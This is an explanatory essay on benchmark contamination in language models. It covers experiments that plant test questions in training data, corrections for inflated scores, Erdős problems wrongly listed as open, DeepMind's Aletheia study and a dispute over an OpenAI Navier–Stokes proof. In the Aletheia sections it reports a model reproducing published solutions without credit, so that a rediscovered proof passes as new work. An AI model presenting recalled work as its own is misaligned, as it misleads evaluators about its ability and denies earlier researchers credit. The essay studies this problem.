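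In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They first removed anything that matched the texts they planned to plant. Then they chose at random whether each test question would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data of the second model in each pair. On the real web, a problem may have many copies because it is easy, famous or instructive, and any of these could also affect how well a model does on it. Choosing the number of copies at random separates the effect of repetition from these other effects.

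The amount by which a leak raises a test score is

inflation = *c* × *g*

where *c* is the share of the questions that leaked and *g* is the gain in accuracy on those questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 200 of them leaked, and the model would have solved half of each group without the leak. If it now solves 80% of the leaked ones, *g* is 30 percentage points and the inflation is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. The model gets 160 leaked questions and 400 others right, for a score of 56% instead of 50%. Completion tests and searches of the training data help to estimate *c*, but they don't reveal *g*.

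In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured *g* within single models. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice test sets, kept 10,000 out of the training data and added others to it several times. Each model in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla after the DeepMind model that popularized it.

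| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

For the largest model, putting four copies of a question in the training data raised accuracy on such questions by about 16 points. So if 30% of a test had leaked four times, the model's score would be about 5 points too high. With 144 copies, it would be 13 points too high.

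The gain also depends on which questions leak. A model that already solves 90% of the leaked questions can gain at most 10 points on them. Suppose instead that the 200 leaked questions are hard, that the model would have solved only 10% of them without the leak, and that it solves 60% of the other 800. Its true score is 50%, but if it answers every leaked question correctly, it scores 68%. Deleting the leaked questions lowers the score only to 60%, because it also removes the hardest questions.

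Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose a correction that keeps every question. Each one contributes

*q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *y*

to the total, where *q* is the probability that the question leaked, *s* is the chance that the model would have solved it anyway, and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer to a question with a *q* of 90% and an *s* of 20% counts as 0.28 instead of 1. To estimate *q*, the developer plants a few test questions at known, random rates and observes how the model's probabilities for those texts change.

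On the Hubble models, about ten planted examples were enough to calibrate *q*, but estimating *s* took far more data. However, *q* provides little information about light contamination. When a question had appeared only once, the best detectors that did not use the clean model ranked it above an unseen question only 53% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had appeared 64 or more times, they ranked it higher over 99% of the time.

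The next study found that leaked questions can help a model a great deal with the rest of the test, although the formula for inflation assumes that they do not help at all.

### Searching an open corpus for duplicates

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, for semantic duplicates of test problems. They searched all of its post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data. Their broad definition of a duplicate also includes texts that pose a more general problem or supply the key idea.

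They first had a model turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. They then compared every test problem with every training text by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists treated as arrows in space, and the result is 1 if they point in the same direction. Similar texts can contain different problems, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared each problem with up to 100 close matches from each of five parts of the data. A stronger Gemini model then checked the matches it flagged.

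One test problem is to write a Python function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, [3]]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The published solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. The search found a training text with a different solution, a function that calls itself whenever it reaches a list inside a list. The two programs share almost no text, but a model that has learned either one can solve the problem.

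The search found duplicates for 76% of the Codeforces problems (an earlier version of the paper gave 78%) and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Olmo's reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in the style of Einstein's riddle. The Olmo team has since fixed this. The search found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of long reasoning stories such as murder mysteries.

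Filters that look for matching text would have caught few of the semantic duplicates. The researchers tried the filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team have described, along with several standard ones. Together, they removed 11% of the duplicates for Codeforces and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and the judge missed 30% of one kind of Codeforces duplicate. But false alarms could make the figures too high. Each problem had up to 500 candidates, and with 500, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about five false matches for a problem with no duplicates. The judge's false-alarm rate was at most 5.5% on pairs that people had labelled. The second check should have removed many of these errors, but the 76% is less certain than the exact copies of ZebraLogic.

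### Gains on problems left out of training

The researchers then split three of the test sets in half and trained Olmo 3 further on copies or semantic duplicates of one half. They tested it on the original problems from both halves and on a related test.

| Test set and extra training | Half used in training | Held-out half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
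| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic: none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: reworded copies | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Olmo improved by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR, although it had trained on only one. Training on texts that were similar to MuSR problems hardly helped, so familiarity with the subject doesn't explain the gain. The results for the other sets are less clear. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems helped mainly with those same problems. Training on duplicates raised the score on held-out problems by 7 points, but that could be chance because each half had only 210 problems. About half of ZebraLogic was already in Olmo's data, so many of the held-out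 puzzles weren't new to the model.

Some of the improvement may also have come from training on a much stronger model's work. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions that Olmo trained on, and gains on MuSR were larger when a better model wrote the solutions.

A second experiment aimed for a realistic rate of duplication. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given problem. They mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary post-training data at this rate and trained three models on it for ten passes. On held-out problems, the models finished 10 to 11 points ahead of matching models trained without the duplicates. Part of Olmo's lead arose because the matching model got worse. The rate is also high for MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data, whereas MBPP includes common tasks such as flattening a list, which many programming lessons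 explain.

These results show how badly an evaluator without a clean twin can underestimate inflation. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B finished 13.2 points ahead of its twin on the half with duplicates and 9.9 points ahead on the other half. Its total score was therefore inflated by

0.5 × 13.2 + 0.5 × 9.9 ≈ 11.6 points

If the halves are equally difficult, an evaluator who has only the contaminated model's scores sees a gap of 3.3 points between them. Using that gap as *g* gives an estimated inflation of 0.5 × 3.3, or about 1.7 points. The usual comparison between leaked and unleaked questions misses most of the effect because scores rose on both.

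The gains on held-out problems also make it harder to distinguish recall from reasoning. Reasoning has to work on unseen problems of the same kind. If "the same kind" means other MuSR stories, Olmo's improvement on the held-out stories counts as reasoning. If it means any mystery that requires deduction, the improvement may not count, because Olmo did no better on a related set of detective stories. Similarly, someone who practises on half of a writer's murder mysteries may get better at the other half by learning how that writer hides the killer.

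Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning a gain that extends to other problems in the same test but not to related tests. The evidence that the gain doesn't extend to related tests is weak. Olmo scored 28% on the detective stories when guessing would give about 24%, so the stories were probably too hard to reveal a modest improvement. The related test for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which was a less close match. The most closely matched tests were MBPP and HumanEval, and training on MBPP duplicates raised Olmo's HumanEval score by almost 12 points, so something broader than the MBPP format may have carried over.

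Success on held-out MuSR stories is good evidence that a model can solve MuSR stories, but much weaker evidence that it can do deduction in general. Neither deleting the leaked problems nor writing more of the same type would fix this weakness.

### Documents that show a procedure

A model trained on one problem may learn a method that it can apply to others. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the sources of such methods without adding anything to the training data. They used influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their effect on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones that it could usually solve.

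| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer there | 7.4% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. Twenty questions asked for the slope of a line through two points, which is

slope = (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

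For all 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included at least one that gave the method for calculating a slope as a formula or as code, such as a short JavaScript function. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. This was rare for factual questions.

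The contrast arises partly because few documents contain the answer to a particular sum. A search of part of the sample found a complete answer for only one of 20 arithmetic questions, so complete answers had little chance of ranking highly. But the search also found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20, and those documents weren't among the most influential. Ruis and colleagues looked at only a fraction of the pretraining data and none of the post-training data. They don't conclude that contamination is harmless, and their questions were not famous problems with many published copies. The study is good evidence that models can apply a learned procedure to new numbers, but it doesn't show that they do so when the solution was in the data.

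It also shows a problem with the idea of a semantic duplicate. The JavaScript function would probably contaminate a test that asked for a slope program under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, but Ruis and colleagues treat it as the kind of document from which a model learns to reason.

### How quickly the effect fades

A model may lose nearly all the benefit of having seen a problem as it trains further. Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued training it on new text. After about 12 billion more tokens, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. When they instead continued training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the model kept some of its advantage on the questions it had seen.

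They found the same effect in the 7-billion-parameter version of an earlier Olmo model. Adding four copies of several test sets to the training data raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

One cause is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a constant learning rate, the share of an earlier update that remains after *T* steps is

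(1 − learning rate × weight decay)^*T*

For example, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of an earlier weight update remains after 100,000 steps. The models in the experiments forgot even faster. Bordt and colleagues therefore estimate that Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, had forgotten the first 10% of its training data by the end of training. This estimate assumes a weight decay of 0.1, and they did not test the model directly.

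Forgetting probably does less to offset contamination for a well-known old problem, because copies of it can appear throughout the training data. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, scores rose most on questions whose copies were spread evenly through training, less on those whose copies came mostly near the end, and least on those whose copies came mostly near the beginning. An obscure problem with a single early copy is much safer to use as a test.

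The amount of other text matters too. The Hubble models memorized a passage better when the same number of copies appeared in the smaller training set. Doubling both the copies and the other text should therefore leave memorization roughly unchanged, so a larger web crawl won't necessarily reduce memorization of a popular problem, since it may also contain more copies.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied problems that require a model to write out a solution. They trained models with up to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores changed little with up to ten copies but were almost perfect with around 100. Even one copy raised the probability that the model assigned to the published solutions, so a probability test might detect a leak that has no effect on the score.

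When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the models solved almost none of them, even after training on 316 copies of the originals. Olmo, by contrast, improved on new MuSR stories. This is probably because the tiny models couldn't do competition mathematics to begin with and could only memorize the text, while Olmo could already solve two-thirds of the MuSR problems and so had more existing ability to improve.

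Long solutions are also harder to recall. If a model had a 99% chance of staying on a memorized text at each token, it would reproduce 100 tokens about 37% of the time and 400 tokens about 2% of the time. Heavy repetition in training can raise that chance as the model goes along, but raising the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, can undo this effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the accuracy of the largest model trained with 316 copies fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on those of 400.

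### What post-training brings back

By the end of further pretraining, Kocyigit and Yildirim's models had lost almost all of the advantage they gained from five planted copies. The researchers then gave the contaminated and clean models the same post-training, on practice problems that did not include the test questions. The contaminated models moved ahead again, in most cases by 2 to 4 points.

They compared two kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, which rewards solutions it writes itself.

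| | Leaked tests (GSM8K and MBPP) | Related tests (GSM-Plus and HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | Contaminated models ahead, usually by more than after reinforcement learning | Almost no advantage |
| After reinforcement learning | Contaminated models ahead | A smaller advantage |

Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that supervised fine-tuning brings out memorized answers, while reinforcement learning turns some of what a model saw into more general skill. In mathematics, the gap between a model's advantage on the leaked test, GSM8K, and on a related test, GSM-Plus, grew with model size after supervised fine-tuning and shrank after reinforcement learning. However, GSM-Plus questions are edited versions of GSM8K questions, so a model could do better on them by remembering the originals. Gains on HumanEval are better evidence of general skill because its problems were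 written separately.

The differences are also close to the limit of what these tests can detect. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If two models each solve about half of them, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is nearly 4 points, even before accounting for variation between training runs of the same model. The return of the advantage is believable mainly because it appeared in almost every model and in both subjects.

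Schaeffer and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning made their models better at predicting the MATH test solutions when earlier training had included fewer than ten copies of them, but worse when it had included more, apparently because the new training overwrote memorized text. Kocyigit and Yildirim used five copies, which is in the lower range, so the two results are compatible, though the models and measurements differ too much for a close comparison.

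Post-training can therefore hide a leak from one test and increase its effect on another. It hid the leak when Qwen models had to complete partial MATH-500 problems.

### When equal averages hide a leak

Equal scores from a contaminated model and an otherwise identical clean one do not prove that the leak had no effect. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and kept the other 659 out. They had both the clean and contaminated models attempt every question 50 times. The clean model solved 22% on average and the contaminated one 54%. If the unleaked questions gained nothing, the gain on the leaked ones works out to about 65 points.

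Some researchers try to undo the effects of contamination by changing how a model chooses its words, so that it is less likely to follow a memorized solution. One method, LNE-blocking, brought the contaminated model's average score to within about 2 points of the clean model's. But some questions were still too easy for the model and others became too hard, and these errors offset each other in the average.

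Suppose that a clean model solves one question 20% of the time and another 80% of the time, and that a treated model does the reverse. Both average 50%, but the treated model is wrong by 60 points on each question. In general, if *U* is the total excess and *O* the total shortfall, each divided by the number of questions, then

difference between the averages = |*U* − *O*|

average difference per question = *U* + *O*

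For LNE-blocking, *U* was 10.4 points and *O* was 8.4, so the averages differed by only about 2 points even though the typical question was off by nearly 19. Chance explains little of the 19-point gap, since two sets of 50 attempts by the same clean model differed by about 4 points per question.

The same cancellation could occur in any study that compares only total scores. When Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated models fell back to the clean models' level, they may still have done better on some leaked questions and worse on others. That could be one reason the advantage later returned, but the totals can't confirm it.

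Hou and colleagues also leaked reworded versions of the questions and tested the models on the originals. Rewording removed only part of the effect. On a per-question measure that weights each difficulty level equally, the average difference from the clean model was 25 points, compared with 33 points when the original wording had leaked.

### From small models to large ones

The largest model in any of these planting experiments had 12 billion parameters, and the models that researchers trained from scratch were smaller. They also trained on far less text. Hubble used at most 500 billion tokens, whereas Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3. Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 points in their 124-million-parameter model and by 20 points in their 1.6-billion-parameter model, so large models probably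 learn more from each copy. But large models also train on much more other text, which weakens the effect of any one document.

A leak also does little to raise a strong model's score, except on problems the model couldn't otherwise solve. Contamination should therefore matter most for current models on the hardest old problems, which are also the ones evaluators would most like to use.

The timing of a leak may matter more than the size of the model. A model needs to train on a great deal of new text after the leak to forget the leaked problems, and the ZebraLogic puzzles were in Olmo's reinforcement learning data, near the end of training, so little text followed. A developer's estimate that a model has forgotten its earliest pretraining data doesn't show that it has forgotten test problems added during reinforcement learning.

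In large models, it is probably also true that more copies of a problem help more, that training on new text weakens the memory of it, and that post-training can change how noticeable a leak is. The specific numbers do not carry over, including the threshold of about 100 copies in Schaeffer and colleagues' tiny models and the 10-point gains on held-out MuSR problems. To measure these effects in a large model, its developer could plant a few test questions at random in the training data, as Wei and colleagues suggest, without having to train the model twice. The developers of Apertus, an open model, have already planted texts to study what it memorizes.

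## Erdős problems listed as open but already solved

A well-known list of open Erdős problems contained many whose solutions had been in print for years, and in several cases people discovered this only after a model had produced an answer. It is therefore hard to be sure that nobody has solved a problem. This matters because an evaluator might expect every correct answer to an unsolved problem to come from reasoning, perhaps with some remembered parts, since there is no solution to leak. If the problem has in fact been solved, the evaluator may not know whether the solution was in the training data, whereas a developer who plants a test question there knows exactly which solution leaked.

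### What "open" means in Bloom's database

Paul Erdős scattered his problems across decades of papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom found it hard to track which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In early 2023 he began to collect them in a public database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,179 problems in the database, 483 of them (41%) classed as solved.

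Feng and colleagues cite an explanation that "open" in this database roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. A problem can be listed as open even if nobody has spent an afternoon trying to solve it.

Such searches can easily miss a solution, because the person who proved the result may have used different terms or may not have known that Erdős had asked the question. Such a theorem is a semantic duplicate of the problem, and a model trained on mathematical papers may have seen it. The evaluator then has the wrong date for the solution, which is one of the three dates that determine whether recall is possible. An evaluator who takes "open" literally sets *r*, the chance that a model without the ability still answers correctly, at zero, and treats one correct answer as proof that the model can reason.

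### Ten problems in October 2025

On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He explained that it had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke then reported ten such finds among problems "listed as open" and substantial progress on eleven more, after which OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

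All ten problems already had published solutions, so Sellke's wording was accurate and Weil's was not. Bloom objected publicly, as The Decoder reported, and Weil deleted the post.

GPT-5 found these solutions by searching, much as Gemini Deep Research found answers to medical exam questions, so it did not need to recall them or work them out. The episode is therefore poor evidence that GPT-5 can prove theorems. It is better evidence that the model can find relevant results in the literature, because it had to recognise that a theorem in an old paper answered a question worded differently, and at least one mathematician had already looked for each solution without success.

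### 700 problems, 13 correct answers

In a study led by researchers at Google DeepMind, Feng and colleagues tested a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the database still marked as open. The study appeared in January 2026, and its third version followed in February. Aletheia, which is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, worked on the problems from 2 to 9 December 2025. It checks its proofs in ordinary language before returning them, and 212 of its answers passed as potentially correct.

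A team of mathematicians then reviewed the 212 answers. Most were not experts in the relevant areas, so they quickly narrowed the set to 27 candidates, which a smaller group of experts examined closely. Twelve answers remained ambiguous, often because the question was open-ended. The team classified the other 200 as follows.

| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
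| Technically correct, but not an answer to what Erdős meant | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

The 13 correct answers cover less than 2% of the 700 problems. Some correct answers may be missing from the count, because the team had too few experts to grade the answers Aletheia's checker rejected.

The 50 answers in the middle row contain valid mathematics. In most cases, a term had more than one accepted meaning and Aletheia chose the wrong one. For example, "convolution" can mean two different operations on sequences, and nobody had told Aletheia which conventions Bloom's site used. In other cases, the site or Erdős had misstated the problem. In one paper Erdős restated his problem 75, about infinite graphs, without a condition on the size of the graph, and the site copied that version. Errors like these often make a problem much easier than the intended one.

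Experts did not always agree on whether an answer was correct either. Five mathematicians graded the first answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected that an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They could not resolve the disagreement, so the paper uses an answer from another run.

### Four kinds of success

Feng and colleagues sort the 13 correct answers into four categories.

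| Category | What happened | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia gave what seems to be the first correct solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | It gave what seems to be the first correct answer to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | It gave its own argument, and people later found a solution in the literature | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | It pointed to a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

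Only the first two categories count as new, which makes four problems. The other nine already had solutions.

It can be very hard to tell whether a model rediscovered a solution or identified it in the literature. Problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős published with Donald Newman in 1977, before he posed the question. Aletheia went through their argument and cited their paper only in the last line. Without that line, its answer would have looked like a rediscovery. Whether an answer cites a source is therefore a poor guide to whether the model used one.

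### Why the number of new results kept falling

At one point the team counted nine new solutions. The number fell as they searched the literature, again when they showed the solutions privately to outside experts, and again after they published the paper. The team dropped none of them because of a mathematical error. Each time, the difficulty was establishing what was already in the literature, which the researchers found harder than checking the proofs.

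The count of new results can also only go down, because a single old paper can show that a result is not new, and no amount of searching can rule out such a paper. Feng and colleagues therefore call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

Even a careful search can leave a lot of doubt about whether a problem had already been solved. Suppose, hypothetically, that Aletheia solves 100 problems, 70 of which already have a solution somewhere, and the search finds 80% of those solutions. It finds 56, which leaves 44 problems that appear to have been unsolved. But 14 of those 44, about a third, had already been solved.

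Problems that a model can solve are especially likely to have earlier solutions, because they tend to be the easy ones. Feng and colleagues say that human researchers very rarely duplicate published work, and suggest that the AI solutions are so simple that they would have drawn little attention if a person had found them. They think it plausible that people had also found all the remaining "new" solutions years ago but did not consider them worth publishing. On this view, the problems stayed open because they were obscure, so their time on the list is a bad measure of their difficulty.

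One of the four that still appear new is problem 654. It concerns *n* points in the plane, no four of them on a circle, and asks whether at least one point must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on the vertical axis, at heights 3^*k* and −3^*k*, and half on the horizontal axis, at 2^*k* and −2^*k*. For any point on the vertical axis, the points on the other axis come in pairs at equal distances, so these *n*/2 points provide only *n*/4 distances. The points on its own axis provide fewer than *n*/2 more. The total is below three-quarters of *n*, and the same holds for points on the horizontal axis, so the answer to the question is no. (Four points on a circle would require a power of 3 to equal a power of 2.)

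The counterexample is neat, but it needs no advanced mathematics. Erdős had also asked a harder version in which no three points may lie on a line, which rules out this arrangement. Aletheia also answered that version, but incorrectly. The team's experts judged that none of the four new results would make a research paper on its own. They found problem 1051, which asks whether a certain infinite sum must be irrational, the most interesting. A later collaboration between people and AI extended its solution into a paper.

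### Problem 397 and an olympiad selection test

Write *C*(*k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from 2*k*, so *C*(2) = 6 and *C*(3) = 20. Problem 397 asks whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of such numbers to equal another, if no *k* appears twice. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, because for every *k* from 3 upward

*C*(*k*) × *C*(2*k* − 2) × *C*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 2) = *C*(*k* − 1) × *C*(2*k*) × *C*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 1)

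For *k* = 3, this becomes

*C*(3) × *C*(4) × *C*(50) = *C*(2) × *C*(6) × *C*(49)

The first two numbers on the left multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400, and those on the right to 6 × 924 = 5,544. The left side is therefore too small by a factor of 25/99. The last pair makes up the difference. Neighbouring values of *C* have the ratio

*C*(*x*) / *C*(*x* − 1) = 2(2*x* − 1) / *x*

which is 198/50, or 99/25, when *x* is 50. The same cancellation works for every larger *k*.

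The team later found that the problem was essentially the same as one from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. That problem had been discussed online, where someone called it "too easy". Aletheia may therefore have been solving an old competition problem whose solution was in its training data.

A combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle system later found the same counterexample. Both systems may have learned the olympiad solution, or this may simply be the easiest counterexample to find. It is difficult to tell which without knowing what was in the training data. On problem 652, by contrast, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aletheia relied on different published theorems, so they were not both following the same memorized solution.

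### Problem 1089 and a passing remark

Problem 1089 asks how many points in *d*-dimensional space guarantee at least *n* different distances between them. Erdős called this number *g* and asked for an estimate of it, and in particular whether *g* / *d*^(*n*−1) approaches a limit as *d* grows.

Suppose *n* is 3 and *d* is 100. A large set of points with only two distances between them gives a lower bound for *g*. Aletheia used the 5,050 lists of 101 numbers in which two entries are 1 and the rest are 0. Any two of these lists are √2 apart if they have a 1 in the same position, and 2 apart if they don't. The entries of each list add up to 2, so all the points lie in a flat 100-dimensional slice, and *g* is at least 5,051.

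For the upper bound, Aletheia cited a 1983 theorem of Eiichi Bannai, Etsuko Bannai and Dennis Stanton, which shows that a set in 100 dimensions with only two distances between its points has at most 5,151 points, so *g* is at most 5,152. Dividing the lower and upper bounds by 100² gives about 0.505 and 0.515, and both ratios approach 1/2 as the dimension grows. For any *n* of at least 2, the limit is 1/(*n* − 1)!.

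The team's experts eventually found the answer in a remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai, who seem not to have known Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia never accesses this paper in its written reasoning, so the answer counts as a rediscovery. But it repeatedly mentions the paper's 1983 sequel, which has very similar publication details. Feng and colleagues consider the answer a very likely case of "subconscious" plagiarism.

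That may be too harsh. The sequel contains the harder half of the proof, and the other half follows from the lists of ones and zeros with a little counting. A model that knew the 1983 theorem could have combined the two halves without having seen the remark. Or it might have learned the connection from the remark, and the finished proof would look the same.

### "Subconscious plagiarism" and the reasoning logs

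Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for when an AI system reproduces knowledge from its training without crediting the people it came from. This deprives earlier mathematicians of credit, and evaluators also worry that such recall makes the model look more capable than it is.

Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning logs to see whether it had taken a solution directly from a published source. If it had opened the paper during the run, the result could not count as independent. Researchers can tell from the logs that the model did not access a particular page, but not what it learned in pretraining or post-training, or whether it had encountered the idea in another text that drew on the original solution. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed such leakage. For problem 75, they struggled to tell from the logs whether another model had rediscovered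 or reproduced a 1982 proof, and they dropped the question when they learned that the problem was misstated.

There is evidence beyond the logs for two of the rediscoveries. Problem 659 asks for a set of points with relatively few different distances overall, in which any four points have at least three different distances. Adam Sheffer published essentially the same construction as Aletheia's in a 2014 blog post, but his argument did not cover one possible arrangement of four points, a certain trapezoid, which Aletheia's answer did cover. Aletheia may have remembered the construction, but it must have got the trapezoid step from somewhere other than the post.

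The dates are more informative for problem 935, which concerns repeated prime factors in products of consecutive numbers. Feng and colleagues first counted Aletheia's answer to one part as new. After they published the paper, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that he had posted the same construction on 20 November 2025, in a comment on a nearly identical problem in the database. He posted it after the base model's knowledge cutoff and only 12 days before the experiment began, and the logs show that Aletheia did not open the page. Aletheia is therefore very unlikely to have copied van Doorn. But the construction relies on standard facts about a classical equation, and the team rates the argument as a graduate student's exercise, so the model may well have learned the method from older texts.

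### Problems with no known solution

Recall is a much less plausible explanation when many mathematicians have tried and failed to solve a famous problem. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which was also one of Erdős's problems. Mathematicians had worked on it for 80 years, so an earlier disproof would hardly have gone unnoticed. Fame makes recall more likely for problems known to be solved, because there are more copies of the solution, but less likely for problems listed as open, because an overlooked solution is less likely to exist.

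If nobody has broken a historical cipher, a model has no published decoding to remember. A long decoded text is also fairly easy to check, because a wrong key will almost never produce sensible prose. The model might still be recalling the answer, since an unencrypted copy of a letter might survive in a published collection, and a list of unsolved ciphers can be out of date for the same reasons as a list of open problems.

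### The Navier–Stokes proof

Even when no solution has been published, a model may have learned from unpublished work. This possibility is part of a dispute about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

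On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of AI agents, all running an unreleased model, worked on different versions of the problem. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at a time and took about 88 hours. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced his related result with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

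### Whether the proof is correct

OpenAI released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the theorem is proved regardless of where the ideas came from. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check because the code is public.

There is still some argument about whether OpenAI's proof answers the right question. The proof applies a smooth external force to the fluid, which the official problem allows. According to Scientific American, many experts had imagined the problem without such a force, and it is unclear whether the proof can be extended to that case, so some may regard the force as a loophole. The 50 technically correct answers to Erdős problems raised a similar difficulty, but here the proof follows the official wording and the result is far from trivial.

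### Where the ideas came from

Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress in the preceding week and then adopted their method, and that OpenAI denied this. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster also raised the possibility that the pair's private material in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had played a part.

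OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort. It says it heard on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and only later realised the rumour was connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, or that anyone accessed specific user data. It also says the proofs differ significantly. For the Euler equations, its agents found a singularity without an external force, whereas the pair's result used one. Chief executive Sam Altman likewise wrote that the approaches appeared different.

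But OpenAI adds that it "cannot rule out" that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Mills notes that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out.

The two sides also disagree about private conversations over credit. Buckmaster says that Bubeck pressed to have Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck denies trying to strip anyone of credit for their own work, though he has apologised for one remark. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* says it has not verified either account. This dispute has little bearing on what the model had learned.

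The strongest mathematical reason for suspicion is that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, unlike its Euler proof, uses a method similar to the pair's. Howlett calls the method "forcing", after the external force, and credits it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. However, the method was already public, which weakens this evidence. The European Mathematical Society (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work the OpenAI paper cites. OpenAI's agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and the company says it assigned separate groups to every official version of the problem, including those with a force. The agents could therefore have arrived at forcing without private information.

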